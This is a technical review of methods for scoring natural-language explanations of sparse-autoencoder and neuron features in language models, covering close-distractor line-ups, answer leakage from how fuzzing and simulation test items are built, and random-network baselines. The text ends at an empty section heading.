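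*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a design that needs fewer resources. Language models rate the same descriptions twice, once using random texts on which the described feature is inactive as negatives, and once using texts on which that feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Reporting the two scores separately shows how much of a description's success depends on easy negatives.

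### A line-up of almost identical accounts

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of distant and close distractors. Training a natural language autoencoder rewards an explanation if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, but never compares the explanation with a slightly different one. Denamganaï therefore predicted that the explanations would reveal which activation they came from without reliably showing which statements about that activation were true.

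He tested this on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 40 conversations, he took one activation h from near the end and the verbaliser's explanation of it, which he treated as the true account. He then put this account in a line-up with up to eight false ones. The judge was the autoencoder's own reconstructor R, which turns an account c into an activation. The account's score was

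score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

The cosine is 1 when the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original, and it falls as the angle between them grows. The result for each conversation was the share of false accounts that scored lower than the true one, so the chance level is 0.5 regardless of the number of false accounts.

The distant distractors were explanations of activations from other conversations. The true explanation beat them in all 320 comparisons. For the close distractors, another language model rewrote the true explanation to make one claim false while keeping nearly all of the wording. For example, when a user asked about trademark compliance, the model changed "trademark" to "copyright". The true explanation beat the close distractors only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points over 35 conversations, so the result is about one and a half standard errors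 above chance.

| Distractor | Share beaten by the true account | Average increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Account of another activation | 1.000 | 23.86° |
| True account with one claim made false | 0.602 | 0.06° |
| True account with one word swapped mechanically | 0.480 to 0.509 | 0.05° to 0.24° |

The angles explain why a false claim is so hard to detect. The activation rebuilt from the true account is already about 22° away from the original. Changing one token moves it by another 1.6°, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90°, the new error would satisfy

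cos(new error) = cos(22°) × cos(1.6°)

which gives 22.06°. This increase of 0.06° matches the measured one. The wrong word does change the reconstruction, but hardly makes it worse.

Editing might have turned the accounts into noise, which would also explain a result near chance. To check this, Denamganaï had the reconstructor match each account to one of 40 activations. It succeeded for 95.0% of the original accounts and 94.9% of the rivals, where chance is 2.5%, so the rivals identified their activations as well as the originals did. Denamganaï also cites Chalnev, who independently proposed a similar autoencoder. Its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the cycle of describing and rebuilding worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

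As another control, mechanical swaps replaced one word without making sure that any claim became false. The true account beat the altered version about half the time with each of six ways of choosing the replacement. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than these swaps, but they were slightly easier. The true account beat the rivals more often than it beat the swaps, by 14.5, 9.9 and 14.3 points for one, two and four changed claims (p = 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075). The reconstructor may therefore be weakly sensitive to truth, although the evidence is thin.

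A third possibility is that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in which words lost their usual meanings. Denamganaï tested this by having an outside model paraphrase explanations from 60 conversations. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation from another conversation would have. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. The reconstructor could evidently interpret ordinary English, although about one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction more than 25% as far, for no obvious reason.

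### What the line-up leaves open

The experiment used a single autoencoder and a judge that stood in for a person. Denamganaï describes this stand-in as generous because it has access to the real activation and was trained together with the verbaliser. But a person would have the explanation in front of her, and the true account in the line-up was that same explanation, so she could find it just by comparing the words. The result is therefore better evidence about training than about human readers, since it suggests that training barely penalises the verbaliser for a false detail.

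The cosine may also miss information that the reconstruction contains. A small trained classifier told true accounts from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine. Rewording is a change of style, so the result may not carry over to false claims, and Denamganaï has not yet tried the classifier on them.

It is also uncertain whether the true accounts were true. If the verbaliser had already made a mistake, changing the mistaken claim would produce a second falsehood, and we shouldn't expect the judge to prefer either one. Suppose this happened in a share w of the comparisons, and the judge's accuracy in the rest was A. The observed accuracy would be

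(1 − w)A + w/2

With w = 0.5, an observed 60.2% would mean that A was about 70%. Such errors may be common. Denamganaï cites work by Zhang and Turner on another autoencoder, trained on Qwen2.5-7B, in which a language model judged only 7.6% of the claims in the explanations to be plausible. That figure depends on how strict the judging model was. Checking each original claim against the conversation would make the line-up much easier to interpret.

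All the false claims were about things a judge could check in the conversation, such as whether the user had asked about trademarks. A judge given only the text might therefore solve the line-ups without access to the activation, and Denamganaï has not run this baseline. His results also don't show how well the explanations describe a model's plans or intentions, which may not be apparent from the text.

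### Matching distractors to the claim

Distant distractors are suitable for testing whether an explanation identifies its feature or activation, for instance whether a label is good enough to find the features related to football in a large dictionary. Close distractors test whether the explanation's details are right, which matters if someone will act on them. An investigator who reads that a model was considering a copyright dispute needs to know that it wasn't a trademark dispute. A high score on a test whose wrong answers describe other conversations gives her little assurance of that.

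A test can be made harder in ways other than bringing the distractors closer to the target. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, using less extreme query images changed the target as well as the distractor. Creating distractors by editing one claim at a time is more precise, because a wrong answer then shows which detail the judge failed to distinguish. It also keeps length, style and subject nearly constant, which removes many of the surface cues found in unrelated distractors.

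The main risk with close distractors is that they may be correct. The rewriter in the line-up study sometimes replaced "benefits" with "advantages", which doesn't change the meaning. A separate language model confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the distractors that were supposed to contain one false claim, and Denamganaï left out the others. The problem was milder for Boltz-1, where the feature was active somewhere in 5.8% of the intruders. Removing those trials barely changed the judge's accuracy, but a test built from near neighbours would need a stricter check.

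Each set of distractors also needs its own measured baseline. On the protein trials where the intruder's main amino acid matched the others', rules based only on amino acids were right 1% to 2% of the time, far below both nominal chance and their accuracy on the full set. Subtracting the full set's baseline of about 36% from scores on these trials would make no sense.

Comparisons between models need similar care, as the correlated topic model showed. A large dictionary will usually contain closer neighbours than a small one, so a test that always uses the nearest features as distractors will be harder for the larger dictionary, even if its explanations are just as good. Researchers could instead choose distractors at the same measured similarity for both dictionaries and plot accuracy at several levels of similarity. One dictionary might do better with distant distractors and the other with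 close ones, and a single average would then depend on how many of each kind the test included.

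## Answers leaked by the construction of automated test items

In the protein test, a program could usually find the intruder from the marks alone until Jedryszek and Crook changed how they placed the marks. Chen found that the standard software for scoring explanations of language-model features also builds many test items that reveal their answers.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a score called simulation. A language model receives an explanation and some texts, and predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. If a is the true activation at a token and p is the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens in all the texts:

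r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8.

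Detection is the yes/no test in which the judge decides whether a whole text activates the feature. Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation is about positions in American football. The right answer is "yes" when "tight end" is marked, and "no" when "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about coaches.

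An explanation can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb, but the explanation didn't help it pick out the texts that activate the feature, because most texts contain linking verbs.

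Fuzzing and detection are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $676 for fuzzing, $588 for detection and $3,600 for the cheaper of two simulation methods. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection, and agreed best with people's ratings of the explanations. Fuzzing therefore looks like a good substitute for simulation.

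A fuzzing test needs negative items, and the test's designers must choose which tokens to mark in them. EleutherAI, the research group that develops the scoring software, explained its original method in a 2024 blog post. In every negative item, the software marked the same number of tokens that did not activate the feature, equal to the average number of marks across all examples.

### One fuzzing item, token by token

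Neuronpedia stores the texts and the judges' verdicts from its fuzzing runs. Chen analysed 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Nearly all the examples in these runs were 17 tokens long.

Suppose a feature activates on verbs of returning. I invented the two texts below, but their layout matches that of the stored items. An activating example might be "After two long years abroad, the soldiers returned to their village in the north of Spain", with marks on "returned" and "to". If we count the comma and treat each word as one token, "returned" is the ninth of 17 tokens. A non-activating example might be "The recipe calls for two eggs, a cup of sugar and some freshly grated lemon peel", with marks on "calls", "eggs", "and" and "lemon". Its ninth token, "cup", has no mark.

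The judge is supposed to check whether the marked words are verbs of returning. But a judge who had never seen the explanation could answer both items correctly by saying "yes" if the ninth token is marked and "no" if it isn't.

This works because the software cuts each activating example around the token with the highest activation, which puts the peak on the centre token in 91.3% of them. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of that peak. For the non-activating examples, it picks positions to mark at random, but it resets its random number generator before each draw, so it marks the same positions every time, and these almost never include the centre.

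Chen calls a rule like this explanation-free because it uses how the item was built and ignores both the explanation and the text. The centre rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges on the same runs. If the rule had accepted only the examples with a central peak and rejected every negative, its balanced accuracy would have been ½ × (0.913 + 1) = 0.957. The actual rule did slightly better because the centre token is sometimes active enough to be marked even when the peak is elsewhere.

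The number of marks also reveals the answer. The software gives each negative as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating examples, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which it doesn't mark in the activating examples, so negatives have more marks (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9). Answering "no" whenever an example has the number of marks given to negatives, and "yes" otherwise, scored 0.969.

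Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. A different version might have used a different seed for the random positions. If the positions in the negatives were truly random, the centre token would be marked about 21% of the time in an example with 3.6 marks among 17 tokens. The centre rule would then score 0.880, still above the judges' average. But it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is consistent with a tie (p = 0.16).

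The count rule is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the positions. It still depends on Chen having the rest of the marking procedure right, which seems likely because the relevant logic did not change after November 2024 and the main runs date from early 2025.

### Other versions of the software

Which clue works best depends on the software. Neuronpedia's newer runs, for features of Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule is nearly useless. The count rule works even better than before, because the negatives have about 20 marks and the activating examples about 9. These results come from only 27 runs on 12 features.

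EleutherAI's current software, delphi, uses windows of 32 tokens. By default, the peak activation in an activating example is rarely at any particular position, but delphi always marks the 25th token of a non-activating example. Only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark there, so answering "yes" whenever the 25th token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.957 + 1), or about 0.978.

| Items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Judges' balanced accuracy |
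|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | "No" if the number of marks matches the negatives' | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | "Yes" if the centre token is marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | "No" if the number of marks matches the negatives' | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | "Yes" if the 25th token is unmarked | 0.978 | not available |
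| delphi, default settings | "No" if the number of marks matches the negatives' | 0.944 | not available |

When delphi centres its windows, it puts the peak at the 25th token, so the fixed mark may be a leftover from that mode. With centring on, the mark no longer distinguishes negatives from activating examples, and the rule's score falls to 0.491. But delphi then also tends to mark the last token of a negative, and a rule based on that token scores 0.994, although Chen found this rule only after looking at the data.

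Chen also noticed that the explainer had already seen ten of delphi's fifty activating test examples for each feature when it wrote the explanation. This could raise the score of an explanation that fits those examples but doesn't generalise.

SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), centres its windows on the peak activation, but it uses detection, so the windows contain no marks that a rule could use to find the answer.

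### The most that marks can reveal

We can calculate how well any rule based only on marks could do. Let q₊ be the share of positives to which the rule answers "yes", and q₋ the share of negatives. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + q₊ − q₋)

The best rule answers "yes" to exactly those patterns of marks that are more common among positives than among negatives. The difference q₊ − q₋ then equals the total variation distance between the two groups:

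TV = ½ × Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|

Here s runs over all possible patterns, and p₊(s) and p₋(s) are the shares of positives and negatives with pattern s. So no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above ½ × (1 + TV).

For example, suppose that half of the positives have one mark, 30% have two and 20% have four, while every negative has four. Looking only at the number of marks,

TV = ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.8

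so the limit is 0.9. The rule "no if there are four marks" reaches it, since it gets 80% of the positives and all of the negatives right. If positives and negatives had the same distribution of marks, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score exactly 0.5.

The limit doesn't apply to a judge that also uses the text. Judges in delphi see five examples at once, so a judge might notice that the marked words in three examples are all verbs of motion and reject the other two. It could do this without the explanation, even if the marks were perfectly matched. Chen's rules ignore the text, so they can't measure how well this shortcut works.

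### Position and sequence in simulation scores

Centred windows also make simulation easier. On Neuronpedia's stored texts for the 500 features, predicting 1 at the centre token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732. Chen derives the score of this rule for the simple case in which the feature is active only at centre tokens:

r = √[(1 − π)/(1 − π + κ²)]

where π is the share of tokens that are at a centre, and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. With twenty equally strong examples and five inactive ones, all 17 tokens long, π = 1/17 and κ = 0.5, so r is about 0.89. Real features score lower because their activations vary in strength and spread to neighbouring tokens.

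The choice of texts can also leak answers. OpenAI's scoring sets mix the texts that activate a neuron most with random ones, and list the top five first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token. On 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, this scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4's score is not unusually low, since Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

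Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 can't have used it because it never saw the order. But a judge could get some of the same benefit from a text's topic. If the explanation is "football", the judge can predict high activations throughout a football report without knowing which word activates the neuron.

To separate these two kinds of knowledge, we can split the correlation into a part within sequences (the individual texts) and a part between them:

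r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − θ²) + r_b × η × θ

Here r_w is the correlation between the true activations and the predictions after we subtract each sequence's average from both, and r_b is the correlation between those sequence averages, weighted by sequence length. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between sequences, and θ² is the same share for the predictions.

In an example with two texts of four tokens each, the activation is 8 at the third token of the first text and 0 everywhere else, so η² = 1/7. One judge predicts 1 throughout the first text and 0 throughout the second. Its predictions vary only between the texts, so θ = 1 and r_b = 1, and it scores η, or 0.38. Another judge predicts 1 at the third token of both texts and 0 elsewhere. Its average prediction is the same for both texts, so θ = 0, and with r_w = 0.71 it scores 0.71 × √(6/7) = 0.65.

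No judge that makes the same prediction for every token in a text can score above η. On the 400 neurons η averages 0.288, so a judge that knew only each text's average activation could beat GPT-4, which scored 0.160. Most of GPT-4's score, however, seems to come from the part within sequences. Putting the published averages into the formula gives about 0.13 for that part, although a calculation from averages is only approximate.

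The split is more informative when we compare two judges. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of this lead came from differences between sequences and only 0.010 from differences within them. Chen found no lead in rank correlation. Jev's lead therefore came mainly from recognising which texts activate a neuron, rather than which words.

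### Whether judges use the clues

A clue can't raise a judge's score unless the judge uses it, and the stored fuzzing runs show little sign that the judges used the centre clue. For the first 50 features, Chen found sixteen items per judge on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were activating examples with an unmarked centre, and the three judges correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were negatives with a marked centre, and all three judges correctly rejected them all. Sixteen items are too few to rule out occasional use, but a judge that relied on the clue would have got most of them wrong.

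The judges are also unlikely to have found the clue, because they get no feedback and nothing obvious points them to the ninth token. EleutherAI wrote that in its early tests fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", although a judge that used the number of marks in these examples could have rejected them easily.

It is less clear whether the judges used the count clue. They tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule was also more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of marks, or both the judges and the rule may do better on features with a few sharp activations.

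*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much scores changed when a language model reworded the explanations. The share of the variance in scores that came from stable differences between features was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A judge that ignored the explanation should give the same answers after any rewording, so the fuzzing judge probably used the explanations, though its answers seem to have depended on their wording as well as their meaning. This evidence is indirect, because the shares would also be low if most features had similar fuzzing scores.

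Training a judge on the items is riskier than prompting one. Chen trained a small model on stored texts from 360 features to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% of that score. When Chen tested the model trained with explanations on texts without the position clue, its score fell to 0.193.

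### Whether the clues change rankings

A judge that uses a clue might still rank features correctly if the clue raises all their scores by about the same amount. Chen tested this. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored texts and on new texts without the position clue. The plan, written before the analysis, was to report harm if the scores on the stored texts followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed the scores on the new texts.

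Instead, the rank correlation was higher with the scores on the new texts (0.732) than with the centre rule's scores (0.512). Chen concluded that the clue was present but that the test did not show that it changed the features' ranking.

This is weaker than showing that the order is unaffected. Chen estimates that noise alone would allow correlations of around 0.9, so some features probably changed rank, although the uncertainty is large with only 49 features. The criterion for harm was also hard to meet. Chen tested it on artificial scores that mixed the centre rule's scores with the new-text scores, and it was first met when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, so a clue that contributed half of the score would have gone undetected.

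The change in level is clearer, with Jev's average falling from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the new ones and 44 of the 49 features scoring lower. The new texts are also longer (64 tokens instead of 17) and half of them are random, compared with a fifth of the stored ones, so the position clue may not explain the whole drop. Still, it would be unwise to compare one SAE's average score on centred windows with another's on uncentred ones.

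Rankings can also be unstable without any leaked answers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated simulation and detection with different random draws of examples from the same corpus. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Chen had a similar problem when using Jev to choose the best of several explanations for a feature. The stored and new texts sometimes led to different choices, but two halves of the same set did so about as often.

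### Repairing the items

Chen built a repair for only one of the three clues.

| Clue | Repair | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The peak is always in the same place | Cut the texts at random offsets | Built and tested |
| Positives and negatives have different marks | Give each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive | Derived, not built |
| Simulation sets mix top texts with random ones | Report the within-sequence part of the score separately | Calculated from existing scores; the clue remains in the items |

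Chen's first attempt to remove the position clue failed. Joining four stored texts into a longer passage produced four peaks in predictable places, and a rule that predicted those places scored 0.496. The version that worked used 64-token windows of ordinary web text, with the peak equally likely to be at any position. The centre rule scored 0.003 on these windows, and the best fixed position, which Chen chose after seeing the results, scored 0.015.

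Making new items requires recomputing the activations, and a small mistake can make them wrong. Language models often receive a special token at the beginning of a text, and GPT-2's activations at the first position are unusually large. When Chen left out the special token, the first real word took its place, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when the token was included.

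The software could easily fix the marks by copying them onto each negative from a random positive of the same length. In the example above, it would copy the marks from the sentence about the soldiers to the recipe, marking "cup" and "of". The two groups would then have the same distribution of marks, so every rule based only on marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. Jedryszek and Crook did something very similar in their protein test, and it brought the marks-only program down to chance, so there is good reason to expect it to work for fuzzing.

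Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a feature may activate on only 0.01% of tokens, so a random sample of texts could contain no positives. A judge that always answered "does not fire" would then have perfect accuracy, regardless of the explanation. Their alternative is to show the judge three texts with low, medium and high activation and ask it to rank them by activation. Random guessing gets the whole order right one time in six.

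This ranking format tests how strongly a feature activates as well as whether it does. For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct explanation with one that swapped medium and high activations. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80, while yes/no and fuzzing-style tests did so for at most 22, because the swap doesn't change which texts activate the feature. The three texts in a ranking item could still differ in how they were cut or selected, so ranking tests need the same checks for leaked answers.

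### Scores with the wrong explanation

A simple check for all these shortcuts is to swap in another feature's explanation, which leaves any clue in the items untouched.

| Judge and test | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation on repaired texts (49 features) | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation on repaired texts (49 features) | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, simulation on OpenAI's texts (400 neurons) | 0.197 | 0.017 |
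| Jev, detection on Neuronpedia's texts (50 features) | 0.803 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fuzzing (median) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, detection (median) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The last two rows come from Paulo and colleagues, and the others from Chen. Chance is 0 for simulation and 0.5 for the other tests, so all these judges scored about at chance when given the wrong explanation.

That is good evidence that they read the explanations, but clues could still have affected their scores. Suppose a judge uses the marks only when it is unclear whether the explanation applies. If the explanation is about tax law and the text is about soldiers, the mismatch is always clear, so the judge answers "no" every time and scores 0.5. The correct explanation would leave more doubtful cases, which the marks could help decide. Testing the judge on repaired items removes this possibility, so the first two rows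 are the most informative.

Chen compared the two judges in those rows with a rule based on the best position for each feature, as determined from its true activations. The rule scores 0.171. Jev beat it on 38 of the 49 features, and 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 score came from differences within sequences. Llama beat the rule on only 25 features, about as many as we would expect by chance, although it did better with the correct explanation than with the wrong one on 41.

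Jev's developer has not disclosed its architecture or its training data, which could include OpenAI's public files. Chen computed the activations for the repaired texts for this study, so Jev is unlikely to have seen those. Llama's result on the same texts also means the main finding doesn't depend on one commercial product. But the study is a preprint by a single author, and until the promised code and data are available, other researchers can't easily check its results.

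Chen recommends publishing the score of the best explanation-free rule next to the judge's score. The judge's score would then count as evidence about the explanation only if the judge beats the rule when given the right explanation and does no better than the rule when given the wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B fails this strict standard on Neuronpedia's stored texts, where it scored 0.386 in simulation and the centre rule scored 0.720, even though the repaired texts show that it does use explanations.

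The rule's score also shows only how much a judge could gain from a clue, not how much it did gain, so it is not a measured baseline. For fuzzing, subtracting the centre rule's 0.979 from the judges' 0.838 gives a negative number, even though the judges may have gained nothing from the clue. A researcher who finds such a gap should repair the items and run the judge again with both correct and wrong explanations.

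## Baselines from untrained networks and random features

Suppose a researcher repairs the test items, and a judge still scores 0.9 with the correct explanations and 0.5 with the wrong ones. This is good evidence that the explanations describe when the features activate, but it doesn't show that the features came from training. An untrained network can contain a feature that activates only on the word "small", and that feature would pass the test easily.

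To find out how much of the score depends on training, we can keep the test as it is and replace the network or the SAE with one that has learned little or nothing. Together with the earlier controls, this gives four scores:

| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | A | B |
| Random network | A₀ | B₀ |

A − B compares the score with that of the control without an explanation, so it measures what the explanation contributes. A − A₀ measures how much the score depends on training. If A is 0.90, B is 0.50 and A₀ is 0.88, the explanations are very informative, but the score provides almost no evidence that training produced the features.

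### A read-out that scored higher on random matrices

An early example comes from research on reading a language model's intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to the activations at a given layer, producing a list of likely next tokens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) improved on this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by first applying a learned transformation, h → Ah + b, with a separate A and b for each layer.

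Either lens can also translate a direction taken from the model's weights into a list of k tokens. If the tokens are all countries, for example, the direction looks interpretable. Belrose and colleagues scored each list by the average similarity between its tokens:

I = (1/k²) × Σ e(tᵢ)·e(tⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j

Here e(t) is the unit vector for token t in a separate word-embedding model. They computed the score for the weights of Pythia 125M and for random matrices made by shuffling those weights. The table shows three of the eight kinds of direction they tested.

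| Source of the directions | Logit lens: real | Logit lens: random | Tuned lens: real | Tuned lens: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output matrices (right singular vectors) | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| Feedforward input matrices (columns) | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Feedforward output matrices (rows) | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

In the last row, the tuned lens scores twice as high as the logit lens on the real weights. But it scores 0.153 on random weights, so its gain over that baseline is only 0.010, about the same as the logit lens's 0.011. The tuned lens probably favours some groups of related tokens whatever direction it receives.

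Belrose and colleagues warn that comparing the two lenses' raw scores would greatly exaggerate the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens. They say the tuned lens's gain over random matrices is consistently larger than the logit lens's, but the tuned lens's gain is smaller for three of the eight kinds of direction. Each lens needs its own baseline for the same reason that ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 did in the image test.

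### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to whole networks. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

| Version | Change to the model |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
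| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors for individual tokens left in place |
| Step 0 | The original weights from before training began |
| Control | Trained weights, but a new random input vector every time a token occurs |

In the control, the word "small" enters the network as a different vector each time it appears, so no feature can respond to it consistently. Heap and colleagues expected chance-level scores only for this version.

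Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each version and layer they studied, so the SAEs were trained even when the language model was not. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and judged the explanations by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection gave similar results. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the smaller models didn't change the overall pattern.

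Randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and the gap between randomised and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which automated scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because many of its concepts correspond to words that occur rarely. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the same way.

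### How structure in the text survives random weights

Suppose the vector that enters a layer is a sum of a few directions, such as one for "small" and one for "dog":

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

W changes the directions but not z₁ and z₂, so an SAE trained on Wx can still find a feature that activates whenever the text contains "small". Each transformer layer also adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input, which helps carry the original token vectors through the network.

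Real layers also include nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks that had them. SAEs needed fewer active features to reconstruct the networks' outputs than to reconstruct their inputs, even when the inputs were random noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve what is already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more for the Pythia results. The control suggests that sparse structure alone isn't enough to make features understandable, because an explanation has to describe something consistent in the text.

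### SAEs with random parts

A baseline can also randomize part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the SAE adds together. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a fully trained language model while keeping either the encoder or the decoder random or nearly random.

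Their frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions while the encoder learns. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, as long as its cosine similarity with the initial direction stays at least 0.8. With a frozen encoder, a fixed random projection determines which texts activate each feature most, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the full results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

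| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes closest to full training on probing but is far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder shows the opposite pattern. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training three times for each SAE, across two language models and three layers in total. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so their word "match" is too strong for most of these comparisons, though many of the gaps are small.

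GPT-4o-mini described 200 features per SAE and scored each description by detection on 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, which is a normalised gain of 0.80 over nominal chance (0.50) and 0.23 over the baseline of 0.87.

However, the soft-frozen SAE, which scored about as well as the fully trained one, is less random than it sounds because its encoder is fully trained. The encoder determines when a feature activates, and the test depends only on that. The frozen encoder is a fairer comparison for this test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Learning when to activate therefore seems to make a large difference to interpretability, even if learning the exact directions does not.

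The soft-frozen directions can also learn more than the cosine limit suggests. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction r is almost at right angles to any particular meaningful direction f. Training could move r to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which still has a cosine of 0.8 with r but now has a cosine of 0.6 with f. The typical cosine between two random directions in this space is about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary f has almost no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any initial direction. This rules out an exact match, but not a large partial one.

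Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest possible cosine with f to about 0.31. Under this tighter limit, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, which supports the view that these scores depend little on precise directions.

**Sparse probing** finds the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive reviews, from texts without it, then applies a simple classifier to that feature alone. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among so many, some will match a concept by luck. The baseline is therefore well above the nominal 0.5, and the normalised gain from full training is 0.44 over nominal chance but only 0.09 over the frozen decoder.

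In causal editing tests, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the language model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing can score about 0.5.

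One of the frozen SAEs for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This small gap is weak evidence that random features are as good as learned ones, because the learned features barely work either. The comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is more informative, because the fully trained SAE scored 0.720 there.

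Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, so good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had found those features.

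### Easy tests or simple features

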